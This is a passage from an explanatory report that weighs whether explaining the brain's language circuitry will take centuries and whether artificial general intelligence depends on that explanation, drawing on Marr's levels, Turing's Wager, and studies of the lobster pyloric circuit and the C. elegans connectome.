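# Will understanding the brain's language circuitry take centuries, and does artificial general intelligence have to wait for it?

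## The argument and what it would take to be true

Neuroscientists know roughly where many of the brain's language circuits lie, but they cannot yet explain how the nerve cells in them turn sounds into meaning or a thought into a sentence. Some expect a full explanation of the brain to take centuries. People often argue from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person, must be at least as far away.

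The argument has no standard statement. Its advocates usually speak of the brain as a whole, and the version about language joins that general view to the special difficulty of language. Written out, it has three steps:

1. Understanding the brain's language circuitry will take centuries (the timing claim).
2. Nobody can build AGI until somebody understands that circuitry (the dependence claim).
3. So AGI is not near.

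If the understanding arrives no earlier than 2200 (the timing claim), and AGI arrives no earlier than the understanding (the dependence claim), then AGI arrives no earlier than 2200. The argument needs both claims. If the timing claim is false, neuroscientists might finish in thirty years and AGI might follow a year later, even if AGI does depend on their work. Engineers could also reach AGI another way while the circuitry stayed mysterious until 2300, which would make the dependence claim false. Someone who gives the timing claim an 80 percent chance and the dependence claim a 50 percent chance, and who treats them as independent, should give a 40 percent chance to both being true. Refuting either claim would remove one reason for thinking AGI is distant, but it would not show that AGI is close, because there may be other reasons that have nothing to do with the brain.

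The dependence claim is also stronger than it may look, because it requires neuroscience to be the only route to intelligent machines. In the McGovern Institute's *McGovern faculty predict the future of neuroscience*, a collection of forecasts from brain researchers at MIT, one contributor bets that real progress in AI over the next 50 to 100 years will come from neuroscience, and hopes for a glimpse of how circuits of neurons produce language, reasoning and mathematics. That bet is about the best route, so one can share it and still reject the dependence claim.

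### Neurons, synapses and maps

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. The junction where one neuron passes a signal to another is a synapse, and a synapse's strength is how large an effect it has on the receiving cell. A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a function, such as keeping up a rhythm or detecting movement. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in part of one, and the connections between them. The debate about centuries concerns this kind of map. Science News uses the same word for a much coarser map of the links between whole brain areas, which researchers draw with magnetic resonance imaging.

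That map would be enormous. The human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons, and its cortex, the folded outer layer, has more than 150 trillion synapses, according to *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the computer science research company Galois.

### What counts as AGI

In this report, AGI means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including work it was not specifically built for. Other definitions are stricter or simply different. Galois requires general abilities that are "essentially indistinguishable from human intelligence". Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AGI safety research, described something closer to a capable agent in *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. Such a system has ideas, makes and carries out plans, comes up with better plans when the first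 ones fail, and can invent technology.

The dependence claim is more plausible under some definitions of artificial general intelligence than others. If the machine must be indistinguishable from a human mind, copying the brain starts to look necessary. If it only has to do the work people do, its internal design is left open. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, took the second view in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), where he described AI as a process "of discovering new routes to intelligence" and denied that it was re-creating human biology. Someone who defends the dependence claim using the strict definition, and then concludes that no machine will soon be able to do most people's jobs, has switched to the second definition partway through the argument.

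### Why language

Other animals signal to one another, some in elaborate ways, but only humans are known to combine words by grammatical rules into an unlimited range of sentences. Galois points out that much of the detailed knowledge of vision and movement came from invasive experiments on rodents and monkeys, and that researchers can't run equivalent experiments on language because these animals lack it. The common ways of imaging a living human brain are generally too coarse to show circuits.

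How much this matters depends partly on whether the cortex repeats one basic circuit everywhere. If it does, what researchers learn about vision in a mouse should carry over, at least in part, to language in a person. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) reported no consensus on whether such a "canonical" circuit exists, and said the basic logic of the cortex was still unknown nearly a century after anatomists first described its organization.

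People tend to take fluent language as a sign of a thinking mind. *Dissociating language and thought* (2023) calls this assumption a fallacy, "good at language -> good at thought", and traces its recent popularity to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. If it is a fallacy, then skill with language and general intelligence are different things, and a complete account of the language circuitry might leave reasoning and planning unexplained. Anyone defending the argument about centuries would then need a further reason why AGI has to wait for the language circuitry in particular.

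Galois comes closest to supplying one, in an essay that lists language, complex reasoning and explicit memory among the processes for which science lacks a theory at the middle scale, between single cells and whole brain regions. Galois writes that the lack of such theories "may be the ultimate limiting factor" for human-like AGI at this time. The claim is hedged with "may" and limited to "human-like" AGI. Galois also allows that the whole worry might be moot, since the first automobile engineers were probably not obsessed with the physiology of horses.

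A more interesting reason comes from Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT. Her team found that many artificial networks can learn to keep track of their position without anything resembling grid cells, the neurons that other researchers had thought necessary for the task. So the brain's way of navigating is one of several that work. But Fiete suggests in the McGovern Institute's *Smart bots* (2023) that a sufficiently complex task might have only one solution, and that language might be that complex. If she is right, any machine that mastered language would have to resemble the brain in some respect. That still wouldn't establish the dependence claim, which requires people to understand the brain first, because builders could arrive at the brain's solution by training a network without understanding the brain at all.

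### Three things "understanding" can mean

Both claims depend on what "understanding" means, and the word is used loosely. The standard way to define it comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who separated three levels of explanation in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the bill should not depend on the order in which goods cross the counter or on whether the customer pays for them in two lots. The middle level is the procedure. The register might store prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying a one when a column passes nine, or it might use binary. The bottom level is the physical parts, which are toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in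 a new one. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a person could know everything about the addition and nothing about the wheels, or study the wheels for years without realizing that the machine adds.

For language, the top level covers what a listener works out from a sentence and what a speaker has to decide in order to produce one. Linguists have studied this for generations without studying neurons. The middle level covers the steps the brain takes: in what form it stores words, when it settles on one reading of an ambiguous phrase, and how far it predicts what is coming. Progress here depends on clever experiments and on theory, and it could be quick or slow. The bottom level consists of trillions of cells and synapses, which differ from one person to the next. An estimate of centuries sounds most plausible at this level, because the work grows with the number of parts.

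Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute objected to Marr's scheme in *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), in which the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a London neuroscience institute, put that question to twelve researchers. He said that brains evolved while managing to survive and were never given tasks, so treating them as machines for solving known tasks misleads more than it helps. That may be a fair complaint about how to do neuroscience, but it is a weaker objection to using the levels only to specify which kind of understanding is supposed to take centuries.

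The argument works only if there is one level at which understanding the brain's language circuitry is both centuries away and necessary for building artificial general intelligence. The timing claim is easiest to believe about the physical parts, but few engineers would say that they need the location of every synapse in a person's temporal lobe. The dependence claim is easiest to believe higher up, since a builder plausibly needs some idea of what an intelligent system computes, or at least of how it could learn to compute it. If the two claims are about different levels, no conclusion follows from them, even though each is plausible. The middle of the three levels looks the most promising for a defender of the argument, and it is roughly where Galois puts the gap.

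### Who says centuries

This view has some currency but few named proponents, and the most direct report of it comes from an opponent. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes (2020) writes that "plenty of neuroscientists" regard understanding the human brain as "a centuries-long endeavor". He agrees with them if they mean working out every calculation in the brain and how the cells perform it, but he denies that AGI has to wait for that. On the podcast two years later, he described "a school of thought in neuroscience" whose members hold that the brain is too complicated for AGI to arrive in 100, 200 or 300 years.

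Those numbers are for the arrival of AGI, so the people Byrnes describes have already merged the two claims. He named none of them, had done no survey, and was introducing a position he went on to call overconfident. His account is decent evidence that some neuroscientists hold this view, but very little evidence of how many do.

Noam Chomsky, the founder of modern linguistics, said something similar under his own name, but gave no number. In *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), he told the interviewer that a program is a theory and that people are "eons away" from designing a theory of being smart. This is a very pure form of the dependence claim, because under it, building an intelligent program and having a theory of intelligence are the same achievement. It best fits programs that a person writes line by line, knowing what each line is for. Chomsky did not mention neurons, and the theory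 he found missing belongs to Marr's upper levels.

The word "centuries" appears in a 2015 *New York Times* opinion piece on mind uploading by Kenneth D. Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University. Mind uploading is the idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects to be possible by 2045. *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (Myers 2015) reproduces the passage. Researchers had by then traced the connections in a speck of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and the human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. Miller wrote that nobody had a realistic estimate of when a map of a whole brain would be ready, adding in parentheses, "My wild guess: centuries." His guess was about the map, but a subheading in BioEdge's *Mind the gap*, a short notice of the article, applied it to uploading. Miller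 was far more pessimistic about uploading, writing that the civilization able to do it might lie "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now".

Miller thought the map would be only a first step. The strength of a synapse changes within thousandths of a second as signals pass through it, and over minutes and years as the person learns. Each synapse is a molecular machine with more than 1,000 different proteins. He wrote that giving every connection one fixed strength would be like describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

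Uploading demands all this detail because it has to reproduce one particular person. Myers, a biologist who sides with Miller, says a failed upload might produce somebody else's brain or "a blank blob with a potential to learn". That blob would be useless to a person hoping to live forever, but a great success for a company trying to build AGI. Miller's article therefore gives some support to the timing claim, on the most demanding reading of "understanding", and almost no support to the dependence claim.

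Others gave much shorter estimates, even for uploading. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains for later revival, compared the task to a moon shot that would need heavy spending over decades, according to the foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the three authors who had called the logic of the cortex unknown, replied to Miller that uploads would very likely come "within a century or two at most". Marcus thought Miller had described the brain's complexity reasonably enough but had ignored the pace of technology, and that the ratio between the two is what matters.

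Marcus is also credited with an estimate of 50 years for reverse-engineering the brain. The figure warrants some caution because it is the interviewer who attributes it to him in Nautilus' *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?*, from around 2013. Marcus did not dispute it, but his own forecast was only that "it's going to take a while", because every neuron works differently and so many of them depend on one another.

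None of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's twelve respondents mentioned centuries. The editors sorted the answers under headings that run from "Never", with three people, to "Eventually!", with two. Ahissar's answer was less optimistic than its "Eventually!" heading suggests, since it began by saying that it would take forever. Much of the disagreement comes from what people meant by "understand". Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics put the chance of a complete understanding, with nothing left unspecified, at essentially zero. But he would be content with a coarser description that made good enough predictions, and he hoped for useful ones in psychiatry in the medium term. Dileep George, an AI researcher at DeepMind, declined to guess at a date. He thinks understanding the brain will involve building systems with the flexibility and common sense of people and mapping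 those systems onto the brain's microcircuits. In his view, then, understanding the brain depends partly on building such systems, which is close to the reverse of the claim that artificial general intelligence has to wait until we understand the brain.

The respondents under "Never" were not predicting a very long wait. Botond Roska, of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel, accepted that neuroscientists may one day understand what neural circuits do, down to the single cell. He said they would then have to study each cell, gene and protein, and how these interact at many different scales.

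## Theoretical arguments that the circuitry will resist explanation

Miller's guess of centuries rested on the number of synapses and the molecular detail inside each one. Other writers have argued that the brain will be hard to explain even with better microscopes. Most of them were not trying to estimate how long the work will take, so their arguments may not imply any length of time.

### Inferring a program from its behavior

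The oldest of these arguments comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he answered the objection that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. Turing replied that people might obey laws of behavior that nobody has found. He argued that only observation could reveal such laws, and that scientists could never say they had searched enough to conclude that none exist.

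Turing illustrated this with a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-digit number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number. He suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time to allow, and did not think it would be enough. Later writers named this Turing's Wager and extended it to the brain, whose storage Turing put at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits. They reasoned that if a thousand years is too short for the program, it is far too short for the brain.

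There are about 10^16 numbers to try. In a thousand years of continuous work, an investigator would collect some 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible questions, so the investigator has to guess the rule rather than fill in a table. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, there are 2^1000 possible programs, or roughly 10^301. A sixteen-digit reply carries about 53 binary digits of information, so twenty replies could in principle exclude almost every program that behaves differently from the right one. But nobody can search through 10^301 candidates, and a program that is wrong by one digit may give answers nothing like the correct ones. Modern ciphers depend on much the same difficulty.

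Even perfect predictions of what people say and understand wouldn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as a decimal and a binary cash register do. Observing people's speech and understanding can tell researchers a lot about Marr's top level. It can also rule out some procedures, for instance when people slow down at a particular word, but it can't establish which procedure the brain uses.

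Neuroscientists, however, can observe more than behavior. Someone who read the 1,000 units inside the Manchester computer would have the whole program and could predict every reply by running a copy. Electrodes and scanners give similar but partial access to the brain. They show some of what happens between hearing a sentence and answering it, and each observation rules out procedures that behavior alone would allow. This access is poor in humans, since electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells and scanners have low resolution, but it is enough to make Turing's thousand years a bad guide to how long the work will take.

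Language is also easier to investigate than Turing's program in one respect: people have to be able to learn it from other people's behavior, or it would die out in a generation. Turing presumably wrote his program so that its replies would look patternless. After a few years of listening to people talk, and with whatever help their genes supply, children can tell what new sentences mean and which ones sound wrong. That is close to what Turing defied anyone to do with his program.

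Turing thought the failure to find laws of human behavior was no evidence that people aren't machines. Later in the same paper, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

### Data without a theory

Access to the inside of the brain helps only if researchers know what to look for, and Chomsky has argued that most of them don't. In an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, he accepted that the number of cells is part of the problem, but he also found it plausible that neuroscience has been on the wrong track for a couple of hundred years.

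Chomsky took the argument from the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel. Animals compute when they navigate. An ant keeps track of its position as it wanders, for example, and a bee navigates by the sun. Any device that computes needs parts that can store information, locate it and read it. Neuroscientists mostly study how synapses grow stronger with experience, and Gallistel thinks they will never find those parts by looking there. He thinks they should work down through Marr's levels, starting with the task the animal is performing and searching for the cells last. Chomsky compared current practice to looking under the wrong lamp post. He pointed out that researchers have the complete wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons but still can't predict its behavior. He also admitted that few neuroscientists accept Gallistel's view.

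In his best-known illustration, Chomsky imagines a university that closes its physics department and feeds endless videotapes of the world outside the window into a very large computer. He thought that statistical analysis of the tapes would predict what happens next outside the window better than the physicists could, but that nobody would learn any physics from it.

An essay in Inference, an online review of the sciences, uses an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel to show that collecting more observations may not supply the concept that explains them. Someone who records which things float will notice that wood floats and iron sinks, then find exceptions such as very dense woods and hollow iron balls. A longer record only adds more exceptions. The concept of density explains all of these cases, but it isn't one of the recorded observations. The essay mentions that the Allen Institute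 for Brain Science had collected 1.8 petabytes of data, or 1.8 million gigabytes, in its work on the mouse brain.

These arguments are persuasive about what an explanation needs, but less so about whether collecting data first is useless. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from observations by Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun goes around the earth. A map of every connection in a brain would likewise be available to anyone who later thought of a better question, although the biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Katz also quotes, called making one a "form of insanity".

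We also can't get a date from this argument. If neuroscientists lack a theory, the wait lasts until somebody thinks of one, which could be next year or never. Chomsky is also hard to cite in support of the claim that artificial general intelligence must wait for an understanding of the brain, because he grants in his videotape example that a machine could predict better than the physicists while its builders understood nothing.

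### Phrases and cells

For language, linguists have partly met Chomsky's demand through decades of work on detailed theories of what a speaker knows. Connecting those theories to the brain remains difficult. In 2005 the neuroscientist David Poeppel and the linguist David Embick described two obstacles, both of which arise even in a simple sentence such as "The dog that chased the cats was tired."

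A linguist would say that the first six words form a phrase with a clause inside it. The dog has the role of chaser, and the cats the role of chased. The verb is "was", not "were", because it agrees with "dog", which has a singular feature, even though the plural "cats" is closer. A listener processes all of this in about two seconds.

Poeppel and Embick's "granularity mismatch" is the difference in detail between the linguist's description and the typical brain experiment. An experimenter might compare brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of unconnected words, and report that some region responds to syntax. That one label covers building the phrase, assigning the roles and checking the agreement, which linguists treat as separate operations. Better experiments can narrow this gap, and researchers know roughly how to design them.

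Their other obstacle, "ontological incommensurability", would remain even if instruments could record every impulse of every cell while someone heard the sentence. The record would contain cells, impulses and rhythms, but nothing marked "phrase" or "singular". Nobody knows whether a phrase corresponds to a group of cells firing together, a pattern spread over time, a brief change in some synapses, or nothing in particular. A book review in *Inference* makes the broader claim that no one knows what a symbol is in the brain. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) still includes recursion (the embedding of one phrase in another) and roles such as chaser and chased among the concepts that researchers find hard to define in measurable terms.

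The same difficulty arises outside language. Psychologists derived the "Big Five" personality traits statistically from the answers of thousands of people, but *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* reports that the traits do not map robustly onto brain measures such as the thickness of the cortex.

There has been some progress since 2005, mostly on speech sounds. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Federico Adolfi reported "exciting progress" on how the brain handles syllables and distinctive features, the small differences between speech sounds, such as the vocal cord vibration in "b" but not "p". They still considered it harder to match the units of language to the units of the brain than to locate language in the brain.

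Poeppel and Embick's remedy, as Knott (2014) describes it, is for linguists to restate syntax in terms of general kinds of computation, such as joining two items into one or putting items in order. A group of cells might recognizably do either of these. *Neuro-computational models of language processing* reviews another approach, which is to write a program that works through a sentence and then compare its steps with brain signals. Such a program might count the unfinished phrases at each word. In the example, the count would rise when the clause about the cats begins and fall after "cats", and the experimenter could check whether some brain signal rises and falls with it.

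A good match between a language model and the brain would be evidence for the program, but researchers have no established standard for what counts as a successful match, according to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026). In vision, by contrast, they could check their models against a known hierarchy of brain regions.

The mapping problem is real, and twenty years of work have made little progress on it, but that does not imply that solving it will take centuries. Genetics once had a similar gap. When biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, they could predict the proportions of traits among the offspring of a cross, but nobody knew what a hereditary factor was chemically. The structure of DNA supplied most of the answer in 1953, and the gene of molecular biology turned out not to be quite the unit Mendel had imagined. The linguist's concept of a phrase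 may change in the same way. Genetics is a single case, picked with hindsight, but it shows that two sciences can develop a common vocabulary within about fifty years.

### Levels that run together

Any mapping from phrases to cells assumes that cells are the right level of explanation. The cognitive scientist Mark Changizi doubted this in a 2011 magazine article, which *Mark Changizi on why we're not going to build an artificial human* (2017) quotes at length. Engineers design computers so that a person can think about logic gates, the small units that combine ones and zeros, and ignore the voltages in the transistors underneath. Evolved circuits don't have to be understandable in this way. In simulations, circuits that evolve come to depend on incidental properties of the transistors, until it hardly makes sense to describe them in terms of gates. Because brains also evolved, Changizi concluded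 that neural circuits probably can't be understood in terms of neurons, and that researchers may have to go below the neuron, "Perhaps all the way down."

If Changizi is right, this is a serious argument for the timing claim. The argument about centuries looked most promising at Marr's middle level, the brain's procedure for handling a sentence. On Changizi's view, nobody could state that procedure without the molecular details, so slow work on the physical parts would delay an account of the procedure too. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes adds that a neuron probably has dozens of side effects besides its main function, and that evolution will sometimes have used them. For example, a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, also acts as a spring if something pulls on it.

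But brains have to work with unreliable parts, which limits how much one level can depend on the details of the level below. Cells replace many of the proteins in a synapse within days or weeks, yet some memories last for decades. People can still talk with a mild fever or after three cups of coffee. No two children have the same arrangement of brain cells, but nearly all of them learn to speak. A circuit that relied on the quirks of a particular molecule would tend to fail under changes like these, so natural selection should favor circuits that tolerate them. The nerve impulse also separates the levels to some extent. It is all-or-nothing, and a disturbance too small to trigger one usually dies away, roughly as a logic gate ignores small errors in voltage.

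This means that Changizi's conclusion doesn't follow from evolution alone, and he seems to have known it, since he wrote "probably" and "may". He could still be right, because a function can be both robust and very complicated, and much of the signaling inside a neuron is graded, with no clean threshold.

### Simple systems that lack a simple explanation

Byrnes worried more generally that simple parts can produce a recognizable pattern for reasons so complicated that the best available explanation is "we simulated it and that's what happens". His examples included evolved circuits, small nervous systems, and two mathematical problems that were unsolved when he wrote in 2020.

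One of Byrnes's examples was the fifth Busy Beaver number. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a short table of rules. Some eventually stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of marks that any machine with five internal states can leave on an initially blank tape before it stops. To find it, mathematicians have to settle which of the nearly 17 trillion possible machines ever stop. Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The zeros of this function are the points where its value is zero, and the hypothesis says that all the important ones lie on a single line. Computers had checked an enormous number of them without finding an exception, but nobody could explain why they all lay on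 the line.

An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved in 2024 that the fifth busy beaver number is 4,098, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

These results weaken the intuition, though less than they might seem to. Byrnes had taken the lack of an explanation for something simple as a sign that some things are practically inexplicable, and in both cases an answer arrived within a few years. But he had always assumed that the Riemann hypothesis probably had an explanation, and was struck that 150 years of effort had not produced it. It eventually took 167 years, so a forecast of "centuries" would have been defensible in 1859 but badly wrong in 2020, when the record of human effort gave little sign that an answer was close.

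The Busy Beaver result even supports Byrnes in one respect, because the collaboration proved the answer without finding a single explanation that covered every machine. General methods handled almost all the machines, but about a dozen needed their own proofs. Byrnes also mentioned that for machines with enough states the number is formally undecidable, meaning that no proof from the standard axioms can establish it. That remains true, although he said his argument didn't depend on it.

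The brain differs from both examples because researchers don't have its full definition. Mathematicians had the rules of every machine and the formula for the function, so they needed only better reasoning. Neuroscientists also need measurements from living tissue, which AI that can prove theorems does not by itself provide.

### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence by about 2045. They argued that this would require software based on a deep understanding of cognition, and that research toward such an understanding is slowed by a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". According to the extracts in *Existential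 risk from AI*, they also argued that each step deeper requires more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Even a complete diagram of the parts would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies.

*The Singularity Isn't Near* concludes that the singularity will be "a very long time coming" but gives no number of centuries. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), it also considers two other routes to the software, copying a brain and building something equivalent from scratch, and judges both unlikely by 2045. So it does not quite claim that artificial general intelligence has to wait for an understanding of the brain.

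*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces Kurzweil's answer that the brain is highly repetitive. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognizing units, and argued that the genome is too small to specify a separate design for each. If he is right, researchers have far fewer designs to explain than the number of cells suggests. That depends on whether the cortex repeats one basic circuit, which Marcus and colleagues found to be an open question.

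Allen and Greaves conceded that the complexity must end somewhere, because the brain is finite. How soon it ends depends on how many new questions each answer about the brain raises on average, which nobody has measured. If that number is *r*, each original question leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + ... questions in all. The sum equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than one, and grows without limit otherwise. With *r* at 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A neuroscientist could notice the brake in all three cases, but the last would take fifty times as much work as the first. AI Impacts similarly complained that we can't tell from "slow" progress whether the work will be finished by a given date without some measure of the rate of progress and the work left.

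The history of biology supports Allen and Greaves in part. An essay in Boing Boing (2011) describes how geneticists discovered that cells can silence genes through the proteins that DNA winds around, which reading the DNA sequence would not have revealed. The essay credits such advances to "stubbornly linear small science" and says that knowledge of the brain has grown the same way.

But discovering more detail doesn't always undo an explanation. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with a few equations for the flow of charged particles through a cell's membrane. Biologists have since found many kinds of protein channels that carry this flow, but the equations remain the standard account of how an impulse arises. The brake slows a complete description much more than an explanation of one particular thing.

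It may slow prediction even less. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), Myers attacked the idea of deriving a brain from its genome, pointing out that biologists could not even work out how a protein folds from its sequence. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of what the protein does. But in November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them, without explaining the physical steps by which a protein folds.

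## Experiments on small circuits and complete wiring maps

If the brain's language circuitry will take centuries to explain, biologists should already be struggling to explain much smaller circuits. They have studied some of these for more than forty years, and they know the complete wiring of a few. None of these circuits handles anything like language, and difficulty may not grow in proportion to size. But they show how much scientists can explain when a circuit is small enough to measure almost everything in it.

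### Thirty neurons in a crab's stomach

Crabs and lobsters break up and filter their food with muscles in the stomach wall. The neurons that drive these muscles are in the stomatogastric ganglion, which Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has studied for most of her career. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021), she said the ganglion has 26 to 30 neurons. It is a central pattern generator, a circuit that keeps a rhythm without an outside signal for each beat.

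One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every second and a half in lobsters, and its basic explanation is short. A group of pacemaker cells fires a burst of impulses that silences two other kinds of cell, LP and PY. When the burst ends, both rebound and fire, LP first and PY slightly later. PY inhibits LP, ending its burst, and then the pacemaker cells fire again. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), neuroscientists already had the wiring diagram for this rhythm in 1980, and a fairly good idea of how it worked.

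Ion channels, the proteins behind the nerve impulse, work at different speeds, yet the bursts keep their proportions when the whole rhythm speeds up or slows down. Researchers still only partly understand how real cells manage this. The crab also uses about thirty neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave, and Marder would like to know why it has thirty rather than three. No one fully understands how such circuits switch smoothly between modes, as when an animal goes from a walk to a run. Models with three kinds of ion channel instead of eight tend to break down at these transitions.

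Many of the details can vary without harm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the pyloric circuit with three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker group, LP and PY. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY (150 combinations). They also gave each of the seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to overpower the receiving cell (135,000 combinations). They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

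About a fifth of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of all the circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 percent, fell within the normal range on all 15 features. They included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from the lowest to the highest, and only the one from LP to PY nearly always had to be weak. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports similar variation in more recent pyloric models, where seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of their allowed values.

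These differences between animals make a complete description harder. A list of one lobster's synapse strengths would not describe another lobster's, and a circuit built from the average of the two might not work. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that circuits that look the same in normal conditions can also react differently when an experimenter disturbs them. But the rhythm is easier to explain because it doesn't depend on most of the exact values.

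By 1980, neuroscientists had a good account of the procedure the stomatogastric ganglion carries out, which is Marr's middle level of explanation. The open questions are mostly about the physical parts and how they keep the procedure going when conditions change. The ganglion is therefore a weaker example of failure than "thirty neurons and still no explanation" implies.

Marder's explanation for the success is less encouraging for language. She told Open Philanthropy that she works on this circuit because she knows exactly what it does and can measure whether it is doing it. In most of the brain, nobody knows what a circuit does, so nobody can tell which details a simpler model can leave out. Researchers know roughly what the language system does as a whole, but not what a given patch of cortex contributes. This is the mapping problem that Poeppel and Embick described.

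### A worm with a complete map

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. In 1986 a group in Cambridge published their complete wiring map, or connectome, which it had traced by hand from electron microscope images. The worm is the best test of what a connectome is good for, because biologists have had the worm's for forty years.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the wiring with the signals that pass between neurons. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron, while a microscope recorded the activity of the others from the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein. They held 113 worms still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. By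 a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of those pairs had a working connection, direct or indirect.

The team then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection from the connectome and used gene activity to estimate whether it excited or inhibited the receiving cell. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one. Over all pairs, however, the fit was poor. The usual measure of fit is

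*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair, without using the wiring, scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average.

Wrong estimates of connection strength explained only part of the mismatch. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to suit their measurements, without adding connections, the fit improved but was still poor. Some signals bypass the wiring because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Some of those responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release chemicals in this way.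 The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these chemicals.

The paper acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. The worms were motionless and came from a sluggish strain, and the simulation relied on its own assumptions. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in an animal a millimeter long than in a large brain, although the human cortex has them too. But the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, since many directly connected neurons showed no response to each other.

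The team's atlas of measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the core neurons behind forward and backward crawling, which its developers could check against the same atlas. A simulation of the whole animal is further off. In the blog post *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, ccli (2025) describes a 2024 attempt that covered 136 of the 302 neurons. The simulated worm could only zigzag forward and did not learn. The blogger also noted that about every five years someone promises a full simulation within the next decade.

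The worm supports the timing claim more than the crab does. The complete map of its wiring was published in 1986, and a systematic test of the map's predictions came 37 years later, even though the worm has only 302 neurons. Some of that delay came from a lack of tools. Biologists could not switch on single neurons with light while watching all the others until long after 1986, and once they could, one laboratory tested most of the neurons in the head.

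### An evolved circuit and a designed one

When researchers can't explain an animal's neural circuit, it is hard to know whether their measurements are poor or the circuit is too strange to explain. Electronic hardware removes the problem of poor measurement, since an investigator can read or change any part of it.

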